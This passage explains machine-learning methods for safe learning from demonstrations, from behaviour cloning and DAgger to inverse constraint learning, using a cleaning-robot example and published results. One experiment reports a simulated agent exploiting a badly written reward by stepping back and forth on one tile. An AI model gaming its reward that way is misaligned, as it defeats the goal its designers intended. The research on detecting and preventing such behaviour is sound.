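The exploration methods all need someone to write a cost function, test for failures or label dangerous actions. The owner of a cleaning robot might prefer instead to steer it around the living room by remote control, keeping it well away from the television, and let the robot copy what they did.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest way to copy an expert is behaviour cloning. A program records each state the expert encountered and the action the expert chose, then trains a network to predict the action from the state. This is supervised learning and requires no reward function, cost function or exploration.

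Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a network receives in use resemble those it trained on. A cloned policy can break this assumption because its actions determine which states come next. If the robot drifts 20 centimetres towards the television, it may be somewhere its owner never drove it. It has no example to follow there, so its next action may be worse.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total expected cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

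$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

The policy has at most a $T\epsilon$ chance of making a mistake during the episode, and after the first mistake it may incur the full cost at every remaining step, up to $T$ steps.

Costs can really grow this fast. Suppose the living room has a safe lane and a lane beside the television, and the owner always drives in the safe one. The clone has learned to stay in whichever lane it is in, but it switches by accident in one step out of a thousand. On the owner's recordings its error rate is 0.1%. After an accident, however, it stays in the wrong lane until the next one. A formula that Ross and colleagues take from work by Kääriäinen gives the expected number of steps in the wrong lane:

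$$\frac{T}{2}+\frac12-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}.$$

The average cost is 4.7 for an episode of 100 steps and 17.7 for one of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the cost. A robot that returned to the safe lane immediately after each accident would average 0.1 and 0.2 respectively.

The growth is linear if the policy makes few errors in the states it visits itself. With $\epsilon$ now averaged over those states,

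$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon ,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. The clone in the example does badly by this measure. Its error rate over 100 steps is 4.7% instead of 0.1%, because it hardly ever does what the owner would do in the wrong lane, which is leave it.

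Neither bound guarantees much about an accident that can happen only once. A clone behaves exactly like the expert until its first mistake, so the probability that it knocks over the television exceeds the expert's by at most $T\epsilon$. The linear bound gives the same figure because $u$ is at most 1 for such an accident. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $T\epsilon$ is 1, so the bounds allow any probability of an accident, up to certainty.

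Later research found that episode length matters less in some conditions and far more in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses clones trained to give high probability to the expert's actions. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the squared difference between the clone's and the expert's distributions of whole trajectories is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. This bound does not include the episode's length. But *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that a clone's errors grew strongly with episode length in tasks where the learner could not observe the full state. It suggests that the main cause is that the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, rather than a shortage of data.

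Copying can go much worse when a robot's actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with episode length, even in systems that look harmless. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule this out. Cloning avoids the problem, however, if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. In one set of robot experiments, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. The quadratic bound may therefore matter little when recordings are plentiful and varied, but an afternoon of driving along the same safe lane would not provide enough data or variety.

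### DAgger

Ross and colleagues wanted the expert to provide examples in the places where the learner goes wrong. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself while the software records the states it visits.
3. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those states.
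4. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far and returns to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the resulting policies satisfies the linear bound up to a constant. The bound holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, and the learner does not need to observe it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the example steering. Policies cloned from the person's driving did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after fifteen.

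In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle because its training data didn't include that position. DAgger's learners also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labeled that position and they learned to get out.

This improvement is awkward for safety because the learner collects its most useful data by making mistakes. The expert in step 3 says what the learner should have done but doesn't prevent the mistake. Falling off the track does no lasting harm in the game, which puts the kart back in the middle of the track, but a mistake such as breaking a television does lasting damage.

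In DAgger, the expert can control some of the steps while the learner gathers data. In one version the expert's share is $0.5^{i-1}$ in round $i$, so the expert controls every step in the first round and about 6% in the fifth. This helped slightly in Mario, with an average distance of 3,030 compared with 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. But the software chooses those steps at random, so the expert is no more likely to be in control when danger is near. In the Pong experiments by Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, human overseers blocked actions because they were dangerous.

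An engineer can get some of the same benefit while keeping the expert in control throughout by adding small random errors to the expert's movements, so that the recordings cover more situations and include corrections. The recordings still don't show how to recover from places that the expert would never risk entering.

### Using demonstrations to start reinforcement learning

A clone is trained only to resemble the expert, so it cannot reliably do better. Reinforcement learning can, if the agent gets far enough to earn some reward. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) combined copying with reinforcement learning to train a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints. The hand had to move a ball, open a door, hammer in a nail and turn a pen. People wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality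 headset gave 25 demonstrations of each of the first three tasks, and a trained program supplied the demonstrations for the pen. The researchers also added small random errors to the joints.

Cloned policies alone usually failed. The hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The method, DAPG, therefore starts from the cloned policy and trains it further with reinforcement learning, adding a term to each update that pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions. The weight of this term includes a factor of $0.95^k$ after $k$ updates, and this factor falls to about 8% by the fiftieth update.

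The table shows how many hours of simulated practice the hand needed to succeed 90% of the time. DAPG received a reward only for completing the task, while the agents without demonstrations received one that the researchers had carefully designed to guide them through each stage.

| Task | DAPG | No demonstrations, designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 |
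| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 |

The hand never learned the first three tasks when it had no demonstrations and was rewarded only for completing them. The policies trained with DAPG, which uses demonstrations, also produced more human-like movement and worked better when the ball's size and weight changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues observe that people have robust ideas about how to do these tasks but struggle to express them as a mathematical reward. The demonstrations supplied some of what such a reward would have left out.

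DAPG later worked on real robot hands, where 20 demonstrations per task halved the learning time, according to *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). But the benefit can shrink outside the training conditions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) reports that a policy for the ball task was trained with starting positions in a strip 0.3 metres wide. It succeeded more than 95% of the time in that strip and 69% of the time when the strip was 0.5 metres wide.

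DAPG has no constraints, so the complaint about mathematics doesn't apply to it. But once the demonstrations' influence on training fades, nothing in the method preserves the agent's careful habits. For example, if the owner's demonstrations steer a cleaning robot around the television but the reward counts only clean patches of floor, further training will favour the direct route.

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) relies even more heavily on rewards because its demonstrators made mistakes. Its agent learns a value $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, from recordings that include the reward of every step. Ordinary value learning fails on such data. If every recorded action turned out well, the network may assign high values to all actions in those states, including ones that nobody tried.

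Their method, normalised actor-critic (NAC), makes actions compete. It computes the policy from the values as

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha},\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the policy keeps. When the recordings show that an action did better than expected, the update raises $Q(s,a)$ and lowers $V(s)$, which pushes down the other actions. With four equally likely actions, the demonstrated one rises by three quarters of the step size and each of the others falls by a quarter. A recorded action that did worse than expected has the opposite effect, so the agent doesn't copy the demonstrator's crashes.

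In the racing game Torcs, Gao and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations by replacing the demonstrated action with the one that had the lowest estimated value. Their method, NAC, did better than behaviour cloning and DQfD, a method that combines value learning with imitation. It also did better than both when the demonstrations were about nine hours of driving by three people who were not experts.

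The complaint about relying on hand-written mathematics is fair here, because someone had to write the driving reward. The reward depends on the car's speed along the lane, but it is −10 whenever the car is damaged. Constrained methods try to replace this kind of fixed penalty, which sets no budget for damage.

A smaller experiment shows how an agent can unlearn caution when nobody has written a penalty for carelessness. In a grid world with two routes to a goal, the demonstrations took the longer one. After further training in the environment, NAC switched to the shorter route, while DQfD stayed on the demonstrated one. Gao and colleagues rightly count this as a success for NAC, because the detour in their grid had no purpose. But if an owner had taken the longer route to protect the television, the demonstrations would have looked much the same, and without a penalty for damage, NAC could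 have dropped that detour too.

### When the demonstrator obeyed a different constraint

Demonstrations can also be unsafe by the learner's standards, for example if they were recorded in another house or for a robot with different rules. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) starts from a baseline policy that may come from demonstrations, a teacher or an earlier task, and that may violate the new constraint. Its method, SPACE, adds a step to PCPO, a projection method from the same group. The step comes after the policy is updated to improve reward and before it is projected onto the constraint set, and it moves the policy to within a certain distance of the baseline.

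If the allowed distance from the baseline were fixed and every policy within it were over budget, no policy could satisfy both requirements. SPACE therefore starts with a small distance and increases it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update. The increase is proportional to the squared difference between the current cost and the budget. The agent can rely on the baseline early in training and depart from it later.

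The experiments used the apple-collecting and circle tasks from the CPO paper, two traffic-management tasks and a car-racing game. In the racing game, the car earned reward for covering the track but could use its brakes at most five times. The baseline policy came from recordings of a person playing, and it earned a reward of only about 5.

Yang and colleagues compared SPACE with PCPO and with versions of CPO and PCPO that also rewarded closeness to the baseline. The weight on that extra reward was either constant or reduced over training, as in DAPG. SPACE was the only method that met the cost limit in every task shown. On average, it had ten times fewer violations and 40% more reward than the alternatives. In a traffic-light task, SPACE had a lower final reward than the other methods, but they did not meet the cost limit. In the circle task, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with the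 adjustable distance as with a fixed one.

SPACE partly answers the complaint about reuse, since experience gathered under one constraint speeds up learning under another. It doesn't address the complaint about mathematics, because a person still has to specify the budget and the cost of every step that the projection needs. The demonstrations help the agent learn the task but not what is forbidden.

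### Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous

An agent could instead treat the demonstrated states as evidence of where it is safe to be. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does this with SafeQIL. The agent sees the reward but never the cost, and it learns from recordings of people doing the task safely without trying to reconstruct the constraint.

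SafeQIL trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state came from the demonstrations. In effect, the agent then learns from a mixed reward,

$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\bigl(1-\phi(s)\bigr)\log\phi(s).$$

A step that earns 1 point is worth about 0.89 in a state with $\phi=0.9$ and about −1.97 in a state with $\phi=0.1$. Because these values account for later steps, an action in an unfamiliar state can still score well if it leads back to familiar states, so the agent can learn to recover.

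A high reward could still tempt the agent into unknown territory. SafeQIL therefore also penalises any value in an unfamiliar state that exceeds the value found at a similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which taken literally is the least similar one. The description in words, "closest", is presumably what they meant.)

Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks by steering the robots with a keyboard, none of which incurred any cost. They compared SafeQIL with three other methods. SAC-GAIL ignores the task reward and rewards the agent when a discriminator cannot tell its behavior from the demonstrations. ICRL and VICRL infer a constraint from the demonstrations and train a policy to obey it. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost. The ICRL column shows the result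 for whichever of its two settings had the lower cost.

| Task | Person | No constraint | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to goals | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 7.2, 45 | −0.5, 43 | 21.9, 63 |
| Circling | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 11.9, 34 | 8.2, 34 | 26.3, 5 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | 0.1, 98 | −15.8, 146 | −14.1, 35 |
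| Pushing a box | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | 0.8, 88 | 1.2, 179 | −9.1, 56 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than SAC-GAIL and ICRL in every task. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that it consistently reduces cost compared with methods that infer constraints, but VICRL's average cost was lower than SafeQIL's in three of the four tasks, though only barely in the box task. VICRL's rewards, however, were very poor in two of those tasks. The averages are also uncertain because they come from three training runs per method. In the button task, SafeQIL's average cost was 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

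All the methods look worse when compared with the human demonstrators, who incurred no cost. In the table, only VICRL's average cost in the circling task is below the customary budget of 25. In the goal task, SafeQIL incurred 30% less cost than the unconstrained agent but earned 81% less reward, a trade-off that an engineer would find hard to accept in a real robot.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, nearly all the methods generally got worse. They suspect that the person's driving changed between sessions, so that similar states came with conflicting actions. An owner might steer round the left of the sofa on Monday and the right on Thursday. Both routes are safe, but a learner may struggle to combine them.

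### What the expert left undone

SafeQIL needs no cost function or budget, so it answers the complaint about mathematics. But it replaces the constraint with familiarity, and a state can be unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose the owner never drives over the rug. The rug may be fragile, or it may have already been clean that afternoon. The recordings are the same in both cases, so a policy cloned from them is too.

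This matters little until the owner wants the robot to do something it wasn't shown, such as vacuuming the rug. A clone has no relevant example, and SafeQIL's discriminator would rate the rug as unfamiliar whether or not it was fragile. An agent trained further on reward, like those of Rajeswaran et al. and Gao et al., would drive over a fragile rug as readily as a sturdy one unless someone had written a penalty for it. The owner could restrict the robot to mixtures of behaviour that people have already demonstrated, but then someone has to demonstrate enough of it.

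The learner can infer more from the expert's choices if it also knows what reward the expert gave up. When the rug was clean, the owner lost nothing by driving round it. If the rug was covered in crumbs worth a point each and the owner still went round, a prohibition is a much better explanation. Inverse constraint learning uses this kind of evidence to infer the constraint itself.

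## How can a constraint be inferred from what experts avoid?

Inverse constraint learning starts from the routes an expert could have taken but didn't. If such a route would have earned more reward than the one the expert took, and the expert was trying to earn reward, something on it was probably forbidden.

The learner has to know the reward to recognise such a route. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers the reward from demonstrations, but many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the constraint is unknown as well, the learner can't tell whether the expert avoided the rug because it was forbidden or because the expert disliked it. Most methods therefore take the reward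 as given and infer only the constraint.

The inferred constraint can be no better than the assumed reward. If the robot assumes its owner wanted the shortest path to the dock, but the owner went the long way to pick up crumbs behind the sofa, the robot will wrongly conclude that the direct path is forbidden.

### Treating every shorter route as unsafe

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give an algorithm for this inference. They assume the learner knows the dynamics, the control limits, the start and goal of each demonstration, and what the expert was minimising, such as path length. If the expert's path is the shortest safe one, every shorter path the robot could physically follow must break the unknown constraint.

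The algorithm collects such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one acceptable trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that keeps the trajectory shorter than the expert's, and repeats. In the long run, this samples all the shorter trajectories evenly.

It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, a search over whole-number values, looks for an assignment that satisfies

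$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{shorter path}} O(z)\ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every sampled path. In other words, the expert never entered an unsafe cell, and each shorter path entered at least one.

A shorter path that crosses ten unfamiliar cells does little to show which cell is unsafe, because any of the ten could be. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample paths that change only a small part of the demonstration. If only one point differs, the cell at that point must be unsafe.

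An example on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle shows how much the shorter paths help. Before any demonstration, there are $2^{25}$ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. The table lists how many remain after each demonstration.

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cells the expert visited | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Those cells and the shorter paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

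More demonstrations could not reduce the last three possibilities to one, because they differ in two cells and no shorter path between any start and goal passes through only one of those cells. When several answers remain, the algorithm can still find the cells that are certainly unsafe. It assumes that a cell is safe and tries to solve the integer program. If no solution exists, the cell must be unsafe.

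Chou and colleagues also prove that the learner can be certain only about the outer shell of a forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the robot can move in one step. To reach a point deeper inside, a path has to cross another forbidden point nearer the edge, and that point could be the only reason the expert avoided the path. This matters little for a wheeled robot, which can't reach the middle of a television without touching its edge. But parts of the shell may also be impossible to learn, such as those along a long straight edge, where no shortcut enters the region at just one point.

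People rarely take the shortest path, so a path slightly shorter than theirs may still be safe. In one experiment, people steered a car round a box and between trees in a driving simulator, and the researchers treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the person's. As the cost rose from 90% to 100%, the probability they assigned to the path being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The learned map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments, which they expected because some of the labels were bound to be wrong.

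### Choosing the constraint that makes the demonstrations likely

Scobee and Sastry allow for imperfect experts from the start. They assume that an expert chooses a trajectory $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. Better trajectories are more likely, and forbidden ones have probability zero. Forbidding something makes $Z$ smaller, which raises the probability of every trajectory that is still permitted. Among constraints that no demonstration breaks, the most likely one is therefore the one that rules out the most probability.

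Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen by three routes. The route past the television has a reward of −2, the one round the sofa −4 and the one through the hall −8. In ten demonstrations, the owner goes round the sofa every time.

| Forbidden | Probability of the sofa route | Likelihood of all ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.119 | About 6 in 10 billion |
| Television route | 0.982 | 0.83 |
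| Television and hall routes | 1 | 1 |

If every route were permitted, the owner would pass the television on 88% of trips, so ten trips that all avoid it would be extremely unlikely. If that route is forbidden, the demonstrations are what one would expect. The owner would use the hall on only about 2% of trips if it were permitted, so its absence from ten trips is almost no evidence that it is forbidden. Forbidding it still raises the likelihood of that absence from 0.83 to 1.

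The learner can always raise the likelihood of the demonstrations by forbidding something else that no expert was seen to do. Scobee and Sastry note that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, it always maximizes the likelihood by forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations. This produces over-conservative constraints, which forbid safe behaviour as well as unsafe behaviour, so a robot that learned this way would never enter the hall.

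One remedy is to consider only a library of plausible constraints, and another is to penalise large constraints. Scobee and Sastry instead start with no constraints and add one at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature (a labelled property, such as "on the rug"). At each step, the algorithm picks the candidate that rules out the most remaining probability. This may not find the best combination, but after any number of steps, the chosen constraints rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

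The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit. It measures the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the routes in the demonstrations and the routes the model predicts. In this example, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the sofa route's probability. It is 2.13 with no constraint, 0.018 after forbidding the television route, and 0 after forbidding the hall too. With the researchers' threshold of 0.1, the algorithm keeps the first constraint, which reduces the divergence by 2.11, and rejects the second, which would reduce it by only 0.018.

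The stopping rule uses the divergence rather than the likelihood, because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. With a thousand trips instead of ten, forbidding the hall would multiply the likelihood by about 76 million, but the divergence would still fall by 0.018. The rule therefore ignores the evidence that more trips provide. An owner free to use the hall would be expected to use it about eighteen times in a thousand trips. If the owner never does, either the hall is forbidden or the owner is better at choosing short routes than the model assumes, but the algorithm will still permit the hall in both cases.

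The same ten recordings can lead to a different constraint under a different assumption about how carefully people choose. Dividing all three rewards by 10 describes an owner who cares much less about distance. With these rewards, the model predicts that the owner will take the hall on 40% of trips once the television route is forbidden. Forbidding the hall then reduces the divergence by 0.51, and the algorithm forbids it.

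In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, in that order. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so the demonstrators would rarely have made it even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints the algorithm added were false.

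Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. They first estimated the walkers' reward by applying inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of people crossing the space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the space, but it didn't mark all of the obstacle's cells, and it marked three cells outside it.

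The method can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration breaks. If the owner touches the edge of the rug once in a hundred trips, the method treats that spot as permitted. The probability formula is also exact only when the outcome of each action is certain.

### A neural network as the constraint

An algorithm can't go through candidate states one by one when the state is a robot's position, speed and joint angles. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a neural network to rate each state-action pair. The rating $\zeta(s,a)$ is between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted, and the cost is $1-\zeta(s,a)$. A trajectory's rating is the product of the ratings of its steps, so one forbidden step makes the whole trajectory forbidden.

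Training alternates between the policy and the constraint:

1. The agent trains on the known reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the learned cost within a very small budget. This is the RCPO method of Tessler and colleagues.
2. The software compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's and changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\bigr],$$

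where $\tau$ is a trajectory. This raises the rating of what the expert does and lowers the rating of what the agent does.

3. The agent trains again under the new constraint.

In the kitchen example, the agent first learns to drive past the television. The expert never does that, so the rating of that route falls until the agent has to stop using it. The agent then goes round the sofa, like the expert, and the two terms cancel. The hall keeps a high rating because the agent never had a reason to use it. The network thus learns to forbid the tempting routes that the agent tries but the expert avoids.

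In practice, the two terms do not cancel as cleanly. Liu and colleagues note in a survey that when the agent's states overlap with the expert's, the terms pull the same ratings in opposite directions, which slows training and can mark safe states as forbidden. They describe a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that first identifies which of the agent's states are reliably unsafe, then trains the classifier only on those and the demonstrations.

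A flexible network can also learn to reject everything except the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty, proportional to $|1-\zeta(\tau)|$, on the trajectories of both the expert and the agent. It pushes ratings towards 1 unless lowering them helps explain the demonstrations. Like the stopping threshold in the grid world, the penalty limits how much is forbidden, and a person has to choose its weight, just as they choose the threshold.

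The budget can't be exactly zero because the ratings never quite reach 1, even for harmless steps, and the small shortfalls compound. A trajectory of 1,000 steps, each rated 0.999, has an overall rating of only 0.37.

Retraining the agent after every change to the constraint would take a very long time, so the software reuses the agent's old trajectories for several updates, weighting each step by the ratio of its new rating to its old one. It retrains the agent when the ratings have changed too much for the old trajectories to be reliable.

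In the first experiment, an agent exploited a badly written reward. It was supposed to travel clockwise round a track and got 3 points each time it moved onto a golden tile. Without a constraint, it stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert, who went all the way round. The other two experiments used a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot whose state has 113 numbers. Both could run backwards more easily than forwards, but going more than three units behind the start was forbidden. In all three experiments, the method matched the expert's performance.

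A simpler alternative did similarly well. It adds $\log\zeta$ to the reward as a penalty and trains $\zeta$ to tell the agent from the expert. A plain classifier trained to separate the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent did much worse. The two better methods differed sharply once the researchers moved the learned constraints to other robots.

### Allowing for doubt about the constraint

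All these methods produce a single best constraint, even when several fit the demonstrations equally well. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the possibilities. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called VICRL, which also appeared in the comparison with SafeQIL. For each state and action, its network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over a rating between 0 and 1. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03, so the second indicates much more confidence in the rating.

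During training, the software draws ratings from these distributions, and the agent has to satisfy the constraints from every draw. If the network's rating of the hall is uncertain, some draws will forbid the hall and the agent will tend to keep out. The agent is therefore more cautious where the demonstrations provide little information, which is sensible for safety but can make it too cautious.

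The survey by Liu and colleagues lists related methods for incomplete demonstrations. These include a Bayesian method by Papadimitriou and colleagues for problems with a finite number of states and a 2024 "confidence-aware" method by Subramanian and colleagues.

### How often the learned constraints fail

The benchmark that introduced VICRL compares it with three other methods on five simulated robots and a highway. GACL adds the learned rating to the reward as a penalty, BC2L trains a plain classifier, and MECL is the maximum-likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues. Each cell shows the percentage of 100 test episodes in which the agent broke the true constraint, then the average reward it collected without breaking that constraint. The numbers in the robots' rules are positions along one axis.

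| Task and true constraint | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, at least −3 | 0%, 3,480 | 47%, 870 | 40%, 3,020 | 0%, 3,810 |
| Four-legged robot, at least −3 | 0%, 7,210 | 0%, 12,000 | 0%, 8,550 | 2%, 13,700 |
| Pendulum, at least −0.015 | 100%, 0.9 | 58%, 5.7 | 73%, 1.0 | 39%, 6.6 |
| Walker, at least −3 | 0%, 28 | 0%, 49 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
| Swimmer, at most 0.5 | 42%, 578 | 84%, 141 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 |
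| Highway, at most 40 m/s | 14%, −19.3 | 33%, −0.3 | 31%, 1.0 | 24%, −0.9 |
| Highway, gap of at least 20 m | 19%, −17.0 | 33%, 3.8 | 41%, 2.2 | 31%, 4.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that VICRL generally does best but that no method is consistently better than the others. Averaged over the seven tasks, VICRL broke the constraint in 23% of episodes, GACL in 25%, BC2L in 36% and MECL in 42%. GACL had low violation rates on the highway but drove very poorly there.

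These figures are disappointing for such simple constraints. Each constraint limits a single quantity, and a programmer could write it in one line. The highway gap is a fixed 20 metres, which a car at the permitted 40 metres per second covers in half a second. The gap does not change with weather or traffic, the factors that make a safe gap hard to specify.

The 40% for MECL on the cheetah task also seems inconsistent with the expert-level result that Anwar and colleagues reported for a cheetah with the same limit. Part of the difference may come from how violations were counted. Anwar and colleagues counted them per step, whereas the benchmark counts episodes with any violation. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the constraint at each step would break it at least once in 63% of 1,000-step episodes. The benchmark also adjusted some of the rewards.

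In further tests, Liu and colleagues added random actions to the experts' behaviour so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. All the methods got worse as this share increased. MECL was the most robust, but it did much worse at 80%. A little random noise in the dynamics did no harm and sometimes reduced violations, because it led to stricter constraints. When the highway agent had to learn the speed limit and the gap together, it broke them about as often as before but earned much less reward.

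### Learning without unsafe data

In the neural methods, the agent has to try the high-reward routes that experts avoid so that the network can learn to forbid them. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real living room the agent would have to knock over the television before the network learned to forbid it. ICSDICE, a 2024 method by Quan and colleagues, learns entirely from recordings, but in addition to the expert's it needs previously collected recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint.

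A method from October 2026 removes this requirement for learning the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, train a network to predict the dynamics from the expert's recordings and let it imagine the unsafe routes. (The second researcher is the Chou of the 2018 method, and the idea is recognisably the same.)

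The software starts from a state in a demonstration, adds random changes to the expert's next $H$ actions and predicts what would happen. It scores the result by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H),$$

where $\hat V$ is an estimate of the reward still to come from the last imagined state. Without that last term, a shortcut into a dead end could look like an improvement. If the score is higher than the one for the expert's own actions, the software treats the imagined route as forbidden and trains the constraint network to give it a positive value. Zero or below means permitted.

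Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imagined route must contain at least one forbidden step if the expert is optimal and both the dynamics and the future rewards are exact. Their proof does not fully justify the training, which raises the average value over the whole route and can therefore penalize safe steps along with forbidden ones. They defend this with measurements showing that a large share of the states on such routes were in fact forbidden.

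The method, CF-KKT, gets a second kind of evidence from the demonstrations. It uses the KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) conditions, which the best permitted solution must satisfy. If the expert could gain reward by moving a little closer to the television but doesn't, the constraint must be what stops the expert at that point. On open floor, the constraint can't have this effect. The method penalises a learned constraint that doesn't fit this pattern. It checks one step at a time because checking whole trajectories made training break down on two of the robots.

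Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT and ICSDICE in four simulated mazes. They compared each learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The average was 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, although ICSDICE also had the possibly unsafe recordings. A planner that used the learned region spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with CF-KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. With the true region it still spent up to 6% of its time there, because its controller cut across corners.

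On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was on a four-legged robot, where forbidden steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 and reward was about 10% lower. On two robots, reward also rose. The final policies were trained on recorded steps, excluding those that the constraint marked as unsafe, so the recordings for that stage presumably included unsafe behaviour.

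Inferring a constraint takes far less data when a person already knows its form. For a rule of the form "stay above position $\theta$", a related method needed only one expert trajectory. On the cheetah, where the true limit was −3, it estimated −2.98 and ICSDICE estimated −1.23. On the four-legged robot, with the same limit, the related method estimated −2.05, which forbids almost a unit of safe ground, and ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would let the robot go about a unit too far.

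### What a person still supplies

Inverse constraint learning is the most direct answer so far to the first complaint by Yang and colleagues, because nobody has to write the constraint in mathematics. But all of the main methods here still need a reward, which must be written by hand or learned separately, and CF-KKT also needs that reward to be differentiable. Scobee and Sastry learned theirs from people crossing an empty floor, which is possible only if one can first watch experts where the constraint doesn't apply. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists a few methods that infer rewards and constraints together, though this makes the inference more ambiguous.

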